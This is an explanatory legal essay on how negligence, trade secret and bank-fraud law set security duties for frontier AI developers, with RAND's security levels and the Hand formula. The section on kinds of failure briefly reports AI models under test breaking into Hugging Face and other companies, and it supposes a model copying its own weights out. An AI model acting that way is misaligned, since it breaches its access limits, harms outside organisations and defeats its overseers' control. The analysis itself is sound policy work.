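# Legal standards of care and the security duties of AI developers

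## What AI developers must secure, and what makes a duty enforceable

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They hold models, research and private user data that other people want to steal. They also test models that can break into other people's computer systems. The legal rules on how well they must guard against these risks come from several areas of law, and courts and legislatures developed most of them with other industries in mind. Negligence law makes people pay for injuries they cause by carelessness. Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner keeps confidential. Data-protection law governs the handling of personal information, and consumer-protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. An enforcement hook is any existing rule of this sort that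 someone can use to hold a developer responsible for poor security.

In the United States, the security duties of AI developers depend heavily on general tort law, the law of civil wrongs, partly by default. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan calls the regulation that applies before a model's release "anemic" and expects tort law to fill most of the gap until that changes. Ramakrishnan thinks ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers already.

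### Three kinds of failure

Security at a frontier developer can fail in three ways, and each hurts different people. Someone can steal the model's weights or the company's research secrets. Personal data can leak. Or a model under test can reach systems that its testers didn't give it access to.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, explains why this makes them such an attractive target. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and a thief who has the weights avoids that expense. The thief still needs to know the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word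 or part of one). The stolen copy runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

The developer loses its investment in such a theft, but it may not be the main victim. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer guards a model poorly against its own staff, and an insider steals it and uses one of its dangerous capabilities to kill many people. The victims need never have used the developer's products or signed a contract with it. They may not even have been identifiable at the time of the theft, since a thief can wait before using the model and copies can change hands many times. Weight theft is therefore awkward for the law, because by the time somebody has an injury to sue over, the security lapse may be years old and at least one criminal will have acted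 between the lapse and the harm.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, examines research secrets, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, while a stolen training method could improve every model the thief builds afterward, if it has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Know-how is also harder to protect, because it is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of it can be passed on in a short conversation. Theft usually harms the developer first by shrinking its lead, but some techniques could also make dangerous capabilities easier to reach.

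Distillation is a borderline case in this category. The copier sends a model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, without touching the original weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based companies had done this at scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. RAND includes distillation in its list of ways to attack model weights, but the copier may be using the service the developer sells, so it is less clear that anyone has "broken in".

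Exposure of personal data hurts the people the data describe. They may be users whose conversations leak or workers in the supply chain, as in the breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models. These victims are easier to identify than the victims of weight theft because their names are often in the leaked files. Their injury, or at least the risk of it, begins when the data leak.

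Containment means keeping a model under test from reaching systems it has no permission to use. It failed in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (OpenAI, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #78* that Anthropic's models had also escaped testing and hacked companies. When containment fails in this way, the victims are the organisation that was broken into and anyone who relies on it. The developer's own software carries out the intrusion, so no thief intervenes between the developer and the damage.

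A single event can fall into more than one of these categories. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server, that would be both a containment failure and a theft, and an intruder in a developer's network may take both weights and chat logs. The distinction still matters because a law that gives users a claim over leaked chat logs may give none to a third party harmed by a stolen model.

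### How much security: RAND's five levels

Calling a developer's security poor means little without naming the attacker it should have stopped. A company can be safe from amateur hackers but vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service. RAND therefore defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each tied to a class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions of those attackers, which give rough figures for each attacker's people, time and money.

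| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough scale of the attack | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack indiscriminately | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on local devices |
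| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
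| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Weight storage sits on a completely isolated network |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has all the controls of SL1 and SL2. To build the scale, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights. The experts helped to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. The researchers generally assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level at which the attack it stops became feasible, meaning a score above 1.

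SL2 consists mostly of good industry practice applied without gaps. RAND warns that SL2's threat model leaves out insiders, so the thieving employee in Ramakrishnan's example falls under SL3. From SL4 upwards, the controls start to noticeably reduce productivity. It would therefore be fairly easy to argue that a careful developer should have been at SL2. Arguing for SL5 would be very hard, at least on the 2024 text, because RAND judged then that nobody could achieve it.

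*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for SL5, the top level, published for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security engineers from frontier developers. The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft calls for a network with no outside connections. Inside it, the model weights would sit in enclaves with a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth, to keep the weights from leaving even if other defences fail. The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, and leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

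The scale has limits as a legal standard, and RAND acknowledges most of them. It describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and it does not tell any developer which level to reach. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An expert witness could cite those interviews to support quite different accounts of what defending against a state-level threat requires.

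The scale covers only theft of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend it to research secrets with a parallel set of five levels built around compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and system only the part of the know-how it needs. They accept that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its research secrets at level 2. Neither RAND scale measures the protection of users' personal data. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems as a kind of insider threat and expect defences against states to help, but their draft has no measures specific to misaligned models.

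### Duties, conditions and promises

A developer may have a strong reason to adopt a control even if no one can force it to. It helps to distinguish three kinds of reason.

A legal duty binds a developer whether or not it agrees, and someone else can hold the developer to account for a breach. The clearest example is the duty of care in negligence law, which requires reasonable care towards others. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, this duty does not come from a contract. A company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage, and for AI developers it covers how they store their systems as well as how they build and release them.

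A condition is something the developer must do to receive a legal benefit. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out the US federal definition, under which information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because others do not know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer that fails to protect its training methods does not violate trade secret law, but it may have no trade secret claim if a rival takes them. Its incentive to protect them therefore depends on what the secret is worth to it, not on the danger to other people.

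Several developers voluntarily publish safety frameworks, which are policies that match a model's capabilities to the safeguards the company will apply. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes how a number of them also made voluntary commitments after hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House. The company chooses the wording of its framework and can usually change it, and an outsider generally cannot sue merely because the company fell short. However, a regulator may treat a false public assurance as deception, and a court in a negligence case may take the policy as evidence of what the company knew it should do.

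A rule that two people must approve any copying of model weights might be part of the reasonable care a developer owes to strangers, help show that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, and appear in its published framework. If the developer drops the rule and a thief then steals the model, a stranger injured by it would have to rely on the duty of care.

### Five questions for any law

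Whether a law can do anything about a given failure depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Who can enforce it? In a civil suit, a person or company asks a court to hold another party liable for a wrong and to grant a remedy. In a regulator's action, a public authority uses powers that a statute gives it to investigate a company and to order changes or seek penalties. Some laws leave enforcement entirely to the authority, and then a victim can complain but cannot sue.

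2. What does it protect? The answer might be bodily safety, property, the commercial value of a secret, privacy, or customers' ability to trust what a company tells them. The choice excludes people. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, so a company that spends a fortune cleaning up after an intrusion may be worse placed than one whose machines the intruder wrecked.

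3. What standard does it set? Schuett and colleagues distinguish high-level principles, such as a requirement that systems be "safe and secure", from specific rules, such as a prescribed testing protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and cost more to enforce. The "reasonable care" of negligence is a principle, and so are the "reasonable measures" of trade secret law, which means that a developer may learn exactly what the law required of it only after something has gone wrong.

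4. What must have happened first? One law may require an actual injury, another only a leak, and another nothing more than a dangerous practice or a misleading statement. Stolen weights expose the difference most sharply. A law that waits for an injury gives strangers no claim in the interval between the theft and the first misuse, however careless the developer was.

5. What follows from a breach? A court may award damages, which compensate the victim, and a regulator may impose or seek a fine. A court may also grant an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. Damages arrive after the harm, and no payment gets a copied set of weights back, so for that kind of failure a great deal depends on whether anyone can obtain an order before the theft.

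## How courts judge whether precautions were adequate

In an American negligence suit, a jury usually decides whether a developer took reasonable care. The injured person must show that four things are each more likely than not to be true: that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty by taking too little care, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. Much of the law on breach comes from accidents that did not involve computers, and two of the leading cases are about barges.

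### The reasonable person and the reasonable expert

Jurors compare the defendant with an imaginary, reasonably prudent person in the same position. It doesn't matter how hard the defendant tried. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, gives the example of driving, where the law expects the same care from a professional racing driver and a teenager who has just got a licence. It would likewise expect everyone who builds AI models, paid or unpaid, to know what a reasonably prudent model builder knows. A developer couldn't excuse itself by pleading ignorance of a common technique, but it wouldn't have to adopt cutting-edge research that few people use in practice.

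Expertise raises the required level of care, because jurors compare the defendant with a reasonable person who has the knowledge and skills of the defendant's occupation. Choi suggests that they might compare a model's designer with someone who has the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, and a data cleaner with a high school or college graduate. For a frontier developer's security staff, the natural comparison would be experienced security professionals who know that foreign intelligence services want the model's weights.

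Courts judge doctors and lawyers by the established customs of their profession rather than by ordinary reasonableness. A doctor who follows a recognised minority school of thought is not negligent, even if most colleagues disagree. Choi thinks this customary standard may suit AI developers better, because their methods change quickly and differ between companies. Experts would have to testify about what the industry does, and a court could still punish obviously unacceptable conduct. The weakness is that only a few companies train frontier models, all of them have commercial reasons to spend little on security, and they could together lower a standard based on their own practices.

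### When a whole industry lags

Custom is good evidence of reasonable care because it shows which precautions are practical and affordable. The classic ruling on its limits is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were each towing three barges north along the Atlantic coast, and each lost a barge and its cargo of coal in a gale off New Jersey. A government weather station had broadcast a forecast that would have led a prudent master to shelter at the Delaware Breakwater. Neither tug heard it because the only radios on board were the masters' own, and they weren't working.

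In *The T.J. Hooper*, tried in the Southern District of New York in 1931, a tug owner argued that it had no duty, "statutory or otherwise", to carry radio receivers. Only one coastal towing company supplied them. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand accepted that prudent practice is usually also common practice, but wrote that an industry "never may set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages". The court held the owner liable because a radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and tugs pulling half a mile of heavy barges had much to gain from weather warnings.

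*The T.J. Hooper* directly supports the principle that a company can be negligent for leaving out a precaution that a minority of its peers has adopted. Lawyers often cite the case for the broader idea that a court can find a whole industry careless, but Hand didn't need to go that far. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes going without a radio as common practice at the time. Hand, however, wrote that some tugs had radios and some didn't, so there was no custom either way. Where some firms had thought a device necessary, he was willing to say that they were right and the others "too slack".

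Other courts have gone further. In 1998 a Vermont court cited the Second Circuit's tugboat ruling alongside *Helling v. Carey* (1974). In *Helling*, a Washington court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a routine pressure test for glaucoma, even though the profession did not normally test patients of that age. The ruling stands out because doctors can usually rely on custom.

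With so few frontier developers, one company's precautions could strongly influence how a court judges another's. If one developer physically limited how fast data could leave the place where it stores its model weights, a person injured by weights stolen from another could argue that the second company should have done the same. But it would be hard to find out what precautions each company takes. Kierans and colleagues describe developers' safety practices as highly opaque, and companies have good reason not to publish the details of their defences. Developers' safety frameworks may provide some evidence of custom.

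Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* is less hopeful about negligence law, arguing that developers are liable only if they omit well-established precautions that the plaintiff can prove would have prevented the injury. On this view, a company that does the standard testing before release would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. This states the rule too narrowly, since liability in *The T.J. Hooper* was based on the lack of radios, which most tugs did not have. It is more convincing as a prediction about who wins, because the cargo owners in that case had unusually good evidence. Radios were on sale, a competitor used them, and the master of the Montrose testified that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had received the forecast by radio. A plaintiff who could point only to an untried defence from a research paper would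 have a much harder time.

### Statutes and published standards

A legislature sometimes sets the standard of care by statute. If a driver breaks a traffic safety law and hurts someone, a court can treat the violation as proof of carelessness, a doctrine known as negligence per se. The doctrine applies only if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In the T.J. Hooper case, Judge Learned Hand set aside a federal statute on ships' radios that was in force in 1928. The statute required a transmitter, which a crew needs to call for help, but the tugs had lacked a receiver to get news. A plaintiff would face a similar problem if they relied on a duty to report stolen model weights to show that a developer had stored them carelessly.

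Choi writes that complying with a government or industry standard can be persuasive evidence of reasonable care but does not automatically prove it.

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force through negligence law. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that writes technical standards. Because courts ask what was reasonable, not just what was usual, a plaintiff could ask a court to judge a developer's conduct against the framework even if the developer had never agreed to follow it. That is right in principle, but it only works if the standard is specific enough for a developer to fail it. Choi finds NIST's framework too vague. It lists broad aims such as safety, resilience, privacy and fairness, and leaves the choice of thresholds to "human judgment".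 NIST also concedes in the framework that experts don't agree on how to measure these aims.

Security is easier to judge than fairness because a witness could go through RAND's SL2 controls one at a time and say which ones a developer lacked. Choi also sees some reason for optimism about agreement, since the commercial field is small and its methods are fairly uniform. Choi suggests borrowing from cybersecurity, where the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, and others have begun to list the worst practices. Developers might well agree that nobody should keep a copy of the weights on a laptop, even if they could never agree on the best way to store them.

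### The Hand formula

If neither custom nor a published rule settles the question, a court has to weigh the precaution itself. Judge Learned Hand explained how to do this in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, a tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster carelessly re-tied the mooring lines of the Anna C, a barge loaded with flour, at a pier in New York. The barge broke loose with five others and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. It sank, though two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat if anyone had known it was leaking. The employee in charge of the barge had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose, and later invented a story to explain why. The barge's owner wanted full compensation from the companies responsible for the tug, which replied that the owner should have had someone on board.

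Hand reasoned that a barge owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. P is higher in a storm, or in a crowded wartime harbour where tugs constantly move barges. B includes more than money, and Hand remarked that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, and made it bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand did not decide whether anyone had to be aboard at night, when custom might settle the question.

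Hand put no figures into the formula. To use it with figures, it helps to restate it in marginal form, because a precaution rarely removes a risk altogether. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Here P₀ is the probability of the harm without the precaution and P₁ is the probability with it.

In a hypothetical example, a developer is considering a security control that costs $50 million a year and would cut the yearly chance of weight theft from 5% to 2%. If a theft would cause $1 billion of harm, the control prevents an expected $30 million of harm a year (3% of $1 billion). It costs more than it saves, so leaving it out is not negligent. If a theft would cause $10 billion of harm, the same control saves $300 million a year, and leaving it out is negligent. Leaving it out becomes negligent when the harm from a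 theft exceeds about $1.67 billion.

The marginal form matters most near that point. With a loss of $1.2 billion, the control would reduce the expected loss by $36 million, because it would remove only three of the five percentage points of risk. Multiplying the loss by the whole 5% would give $60 million and wrongly suggest that the developer should have bought the control.

A developer that rightly rejects an expensive control can still be negligent for skipping a cheap one. Suppose a simpler measure costs $5 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from 5% to 4%. Even if a theft would cause a loss of only $1 billion, the measure reduces expected losses by $10 million a year, twice its cost. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff chooses which missing precaution to complain about, and a sensible plaintiff chooses a cheap one that would have prevented the theft.

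### Why nobody can fill in the numbers

The arithmetic is easy once someone supplies the inputs, but for frontier AI nobody can supply them with any confidence.

The probability of theft is hard to estimate because RAND counted only one or two leaks, too few to give a rate. Its feasibility scores help rank defences but don't give a yearly probability.

The size of the loss is even harder to estimate, and it decides the outcome in the invented example. The loss could be as small as the training bill that the thief avoids or as large as the mass killing in Ramakrishnan's example. It depends on what the model can do, who has it, and whether similar capabilities are already available for free. Harm to strangers counts too, so a developer that considers only its own losses will tend to spend too little on precautions.

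Even the burden of precautions is uncertain, because strict controls slow research as well as costing money. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law, unlike stricter forms of liability, can take account of the benefits that models bring to the rest of society. A developer would therefore want a court to consider the harm to the public from delaying a medical tool, for example, as well as the developer's spending on hardware and guards.

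Developers are best placed to improve these estimates, but Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages them from investigating and disclosing risks they don't yet understand. An internal memo estimating the chance of theft at 5% a year would greatly help a plaintiff's case. A developer that never wrote such a memo might look less culpable in court, even though it had been less careful.

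Hindsight distorts judgments about whether precautions were adequate. Jurors are supposed to judge how large the risk looked before the theft, but they know that the theft happened, so they can easily mistake a 2% risk for an obvious one. They also tend to notice the control that would have stopped this thief and overlook the many other attacks the developer had to guard against.

The best remedy for hindsight is evidence from before the event, which Hand had in *The T.J. Hooper*. Four other tows had put in at the Delaware Breakwater that afternoon, and the masters who testified had relied partly on a milder forecast than the one the two tugs missed. Hand valued their decision as "the opinion of impartial experts, formed in the very circumstances". He gave less weight to the Hooper's own master, who also said he would have turned back, because the lawyer's question had described the forecast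 as a "storm warning". In a case about stolen model weights, the comparable evidence would be what other developers did when they received the same threat warning.

### What experts contribute

Few jurors know how a company should store model weights, so both sides usually call expert witnesses. A plaintiff's expert has to explain why a careful company would have had a given extra security control at the time. Showing that the control would have helped is not enough, since almost any extra control would help a little.

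Proving carelessness is expensive, and Ramakrishnan worries that the cost reduces what injured people can get in a settlement and stops some of them from suing. Ramakrishnan proposes letting a plaintiff reach the jury by showing that a model clearly malfunctioned, without further evidence of carelessness. That could help people harmed by a model that broke out of a test, but it would do little for people harmed by a stolen model, which may work exactly as its developer intended.

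### Two banks and their controls

Two federal appeals courts have examined security controls in detail, in disputes over money stolen through online banking. Both applied Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on electronic payments that American states have enacted, rather than negligence law. Under Article 4A, the bank normally bears the loss when a thief makes a transfer from a business customer's account. The bank can shift the loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a security procedure that was "commercially reasonable" and the bank followed it in good faith. The bank must prove this, much as EU data-protection law makes a company prove that its security was adequate. A judge decides what is commercially reasonable, and the procedure doesn't have to be the best available.

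In the First Circuit case *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the customer was a small building company in Maine. In May 2009, thieves who had an employee's login details and the answers to her security questions made six withdrawals totaling $588,851.26 from the company's account at Ocean Bank. The bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83, leaving a loss of $345,444.43.

Ocean Bank had bought the premium version of a widely used security package, with six main controls:

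- company and individual passwords
- a cookie that identified the customer's usual computers
- a risk score from 0 to 1,000 for every login and payment
- challenge questions whenever the score went above 750
- the same questions for any payment above a sum the bank could choose
- a shared network that blocked internet addresses with a history of fraud

In June 2008 the bank lowered the sum that triggered the questions from $100,000 to $1. The change weakened the system because Patco's staff now had to type their answers every time they made a payment, which gave keystroke-logging malware many more chances to capture them, and because suspicious payments now faced no more checks than routine ones. Patco's scores had normally ranged from 10 to 214. The stolen payments scored between 563 and 790, went to people Patco had never paid, and came from a computer the bank had never seen. Nobody at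 the bank reviewed the scores or called Patco.

The First Circuit compared this with what other banks were doing. By 2009 many used tokens, small devices that generate one-time passwords, and Ocean Bank's parent company had used them since at least January 2008. New England community banks without tokens commonly had staff check suspicious payments. Patco's expert testified that all her other clients with the same package used manual reviews or another additional safeguard. Ocean Bank also knew about the danger because it had already suffered at least two similar frauds. The court found the bank's procedures commercially unreasonable because of these "collective failures taken as a whole", and stressed that no single failure was decisive.

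Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012), a law firm's note on the ruling, points out that the bank's chosen technology fully complied with federal guidance on online banking. The bank lost because of how it set up the technology and because it ignored the warnings it received. An AI developer could lose for similar reasons if it bought excellent monitoring software for the servers that hold its model weights but had nobody read the alerts.

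The court threw out Patco's negligence claim because Article 4A already set the duty of care, and sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether Patco had responsibilities of its own. The parties disputed whether malicious software on Patco's computers had caused the theft. A scan had found the remains of such a program and deleted them, along with the key needed to tell what the program had captured.

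In *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit ruled for the bank. Choice, a Missouri company that held money for parties to property sales, lost $440,000 in March 2010 when a thief wired it to Cyprus. A virus on an employee's computer had let the thief use her password and imitate her machine. BancorpSouth had offered four controls: passwords, software that recognised each employee's computer, daily limits on transfers, and "dual control", which requires a second employee to approve each payment. Choice declined the limits. It also declined dual control and signed a waiver. In November 2009 it asked the bank about a scam that stole passwords, and the bank recommended dual control again. Choice refused, saying that one employee was often alone in the office.

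Both sides accepted 2005 guidance from federal bank regulators as a measure of reasonable security. It called for at least two kinds of proof of identity, such as something the user knows and something the user has. A password and a recognised computer met that requirement. But the Eighth Circuit noted that criminals had since learned to imitate a customer's computer, so the 2005 measures might no longer have been enough by 2010. BancorpSouth's security was still reasonable because the bank had kept up by offering dual control. The court concluded that Choice had knowingly taken the risk, and it revived the bank's claim for its legal fees.

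Choice had argued that the bank should have had a person review every payment. The court rejected this, although the lack of human review had counted heavily against Ocean Bank. The facts explain most of the difference. Ocean Bank's software had flagged the suspicious payments, so its staff had only a few to check, and comparable banks were checking theirs. BancorpSouth handled tens of thousands of transfers for about 400,000 accounts. Choice's payments followed no regular pattern, and Choice's expert said only that such reviews "could be a very effective aid". Neither court used Hand's formula, but the results fit it, because checking a few flagged payments catches a lot of fraud at low cost, and reading all the rest would be expensive and catch little more.

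An AI developer could rarely use BancorpSouth's best argument, which was that Choice had turned down a safer option in writing. A stranger harmed by a stolen model would never have been offered one. If anyone had refused a safer option, it would probably be the developer's own management, and rejecting a recommendation from its security team would count against the developer.

Rulings this detailed are rare. Most data-breach suits settle, and many of the others end early because the plaintiffs can't show an injury that would let them sue. Both sides have reason to settle, since experts are expensive and the company would rather not open its security records to its opponents. Even the First Circuit, after 40 pages on Ocean Bank's controls, suggested that the parties consider settling. Negligence cases that reach a jury usually end in a verdict without written reasons. The bank disputes produced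 detailed rulings because the losses were exact sums and the statute left the question of reasonableness to judges, who had to explain their decisions.

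## Trade secret law and the requirement of reasonable measures

In the Ocean Bank and BancorpSouth disputes, judges examined a company's security to decide who should bear the cost of a theft. They do much the same in trade secret cases, but there they usually examine the security of the company that sued. An owner that made too little effort to keep its information secret has no trade secret claim against whoever took it.

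### What can be a trade secret

The federal definition of a trade secret, in 18 U.S.C. § 1839(3), covers almost any kind of business, scientific or technical information, including methods, programs and code, however the owner stores it. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily ascertain it by proper means. The same definition applies to criminal prosecutions and private lawsuits. Theft of trade secrets has been a federal crime since 1996, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016 also let owners sue in federal court. Most states have a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that calls for "efforts that are reasonable under the circumstances".

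The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, sets three conditions for information to count as a trade secret. It must not be generally known or readily accessible to people in the circles that normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And the person lawfully in control of it must have taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret. National courts apply these conditions through their own countries' laws. Sachdev (2025), in *"Reasonable [Cybersecurity] Measures" for Digital Trade Secrets*, expects American courts to also consider the circumstances of each case, although the federal definition doesn't mention them.

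Model weights easily meet both definitions as long as the developer keeps them on its own servers and sells only the model's answers. So do training methods that a developer has neither published nor patented. System prompts, the hidden instructions a company gives its model before the user types anything, are a harder case because the model may repeat them in any conversation. *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, from the law firm Steptoe, suggests that the hidden parts of AI models are in theory better suited to secrecy than to patents, which tend to work best for inventions that others could reverse engineer.

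Published weights can't be trade secrets, because anyone can download them. The data and methods behind an open model can stay secret if the developer releases only the weights. Stolen weights can also lose protection if the thief posts them online. The owner keeps its claim against the thief, but American courts have generally treated information that has spread widely online as no longer secret, however it got there.

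Under the DTSA only the owner can sue for damages. It must show misappropriation, meaning that someone acquired, disclosed or used the secret and knew, or had reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means such as theft, bribery or a breach of confidence. A court can award damages, plus up to twice that amount if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. It can also forbid a threatened misappropriation before it happens, but that order binds the would-be thief, and nobody can use the DTSA to make an owner tighten its security.

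### How courts judge the measures

In March 1969 the photographers Rolfe and Gary Christopher flew over a chemical plant that DuPont was building in Beaumont, Texas, and took sixteen pictures for a client they refused to name. DuPont had a secret process for making methanol, and a trained person could have worked it out from the layout of the equipment, which was visible from the air until construction finished. The Christophers pointed out that they had not trespassed or betrayed any confidence. In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970) the Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, held that their aerial photography was still improper. The court thought a roof over the unfinished plant would be an enormous expense to prevent "nothing more than a school boy's trick". It wrote that owners may need ordinary fences and roofs but need not guard against "the unanticipated, the undetectable,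 or the unpreventable methods of espionage".

The Seventh Circuit brought costs into the analysis more openly in *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991). Rockwell made newspaper printing presses and gave drawings of replacement parts to the outside firms that manufactured them. A rival that employed former Rockwell staff had some of the drawings. Rockwell kept its drawings in a vault, checked badges, made engineers sign drawings out, and had employees and vendors sign confidentiality agreements. But it also let copies pile up outside the vault and let vendors keep drawings in case they received another order. The trial judge thought these lapses so serious that he ended the case without a trial.

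Judge Richard Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit, sent the case back. Tighter control would have cost Rockwell money and slowed down the engineers and vendors who needed the drawings. Except in extreme cases, a jury should decide whether extra secrecy is worth the expense and delay. Posner worried that if the law protected only owners who took "extravagant, productivity-impairing measures", companies would invest less in finding better ways to make things. He also explained that precautions matter as evidence. If an owner guards a drawing closely, a rival who has it probably got it improperly, and the drawing is probably worth something.

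Posner's balancing is close to the Hand formula, and later courts have required only modest precautions. Sachdev cites a Maryland federal court that did not require "the best security measures available", a Colorado one that did not require "extreme measures", and a Florida one that accepted in 2024 that measures can be reasonable even if they fail to stop the theft. A single measure often isn't enough, though, and measures that were reasonable one year may not be reasonable later. Judges decide most of these cases without a trial, so it is hard to extract a specific standard from them. Sachdev also warns against treating the precautions in a successful case as the minimum, because owners in court describe everything they did.

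Trade secret owners usually show reasonable measures through a combination of contracts, access limits, monitoring and exit procedures. Contracts are the cheapest. Hrdy and Lemley, two legal scholars whom Sachdev quotes, note that courts frequently accept nondisclosure agreements and confidentiality stamps even though they cost little to draft, and they caution judges against using the amount spent as the test. Nevada law presumes that an owner made reasonable efforts if the owner marked the information "Confidential" in a reasonably noticeable way, and an opponent needs clear and convincing evidence to overcome the presumption. Contracts and confidentiality stamps can therefore help satisfy the legal requirement even though they would not hinder a foreign intelligence officer.

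Limits on who can use a program can matter more than physical security. In *Turret Labs USA v. CargoSprint* (2022), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of a trade secret suit by the owner of an air cargo program. The owner described the physical security around its servers, but it had let the airline Lufthansa control who could use the program, and it did not allege that Lufthansa or the other users had agreed to keep anything confidential. If users can see how a program works, a judge will look mostly at who has access and whether they have promised confidentiality. This is a concern for companies that sell AI models to the public.

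Monitoring means logging who copies what and reviewing the logs. Exit procedures mean cutting off a departing employee's access, taking back laptops and getting a signed statement that the employee has kept nothing. Exit procedures do little against an employee who copied the files a year earlier, which is roughly what happened at Google.

Sachdev thinks courts describe security measures too loosely. A judge may note that a company had a firewall, for example, although firewalls vary widely in type and quality. Sachdev therefore proposes a framework for judges, juries, lawyers and companies. Users first assess risk by considering the value of the secret, where and how the owner stores it, and who or what may want access to it. They then choose among specific cybersecurity measures, which Sachdev covers in some forty pages, and compare the result with industry standards, best practices and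 regulations.

For a frontier developer, all three factors favor strict security. The weights are worth at least the cost of training them, copies have to be kept on live servers to answer customers, and the people who want them include state agencies. RAND's security levels would fit into the third factor. But the framework is only Sachdev's proposal, developed mainly for marketing secrets such as customer lists. It also does little to overcome existing case law, in which courts have repeatedly said that owners don't need the best security.

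### Google's precautions before a jury

In one AI case, a jury has considered the owner's security measures. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI supercomputers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, while working with two Chinese start-ups, one of which Ding founded. Ding copied text from the files into a notes application on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped Ding avoid immediate detection. Google noticed a later batch of uploads in December 2023.

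To convict Ding of theft, prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the files were trade secrets, and therefore that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect them. The indictment lists what Google did:

- guards, cameras, and badge checks at building entrances, with some floors open only to certain staff
- identification of every device before it could join the company network, and two-factor authentication for every employee
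- software that monitored and logged certain data transfers
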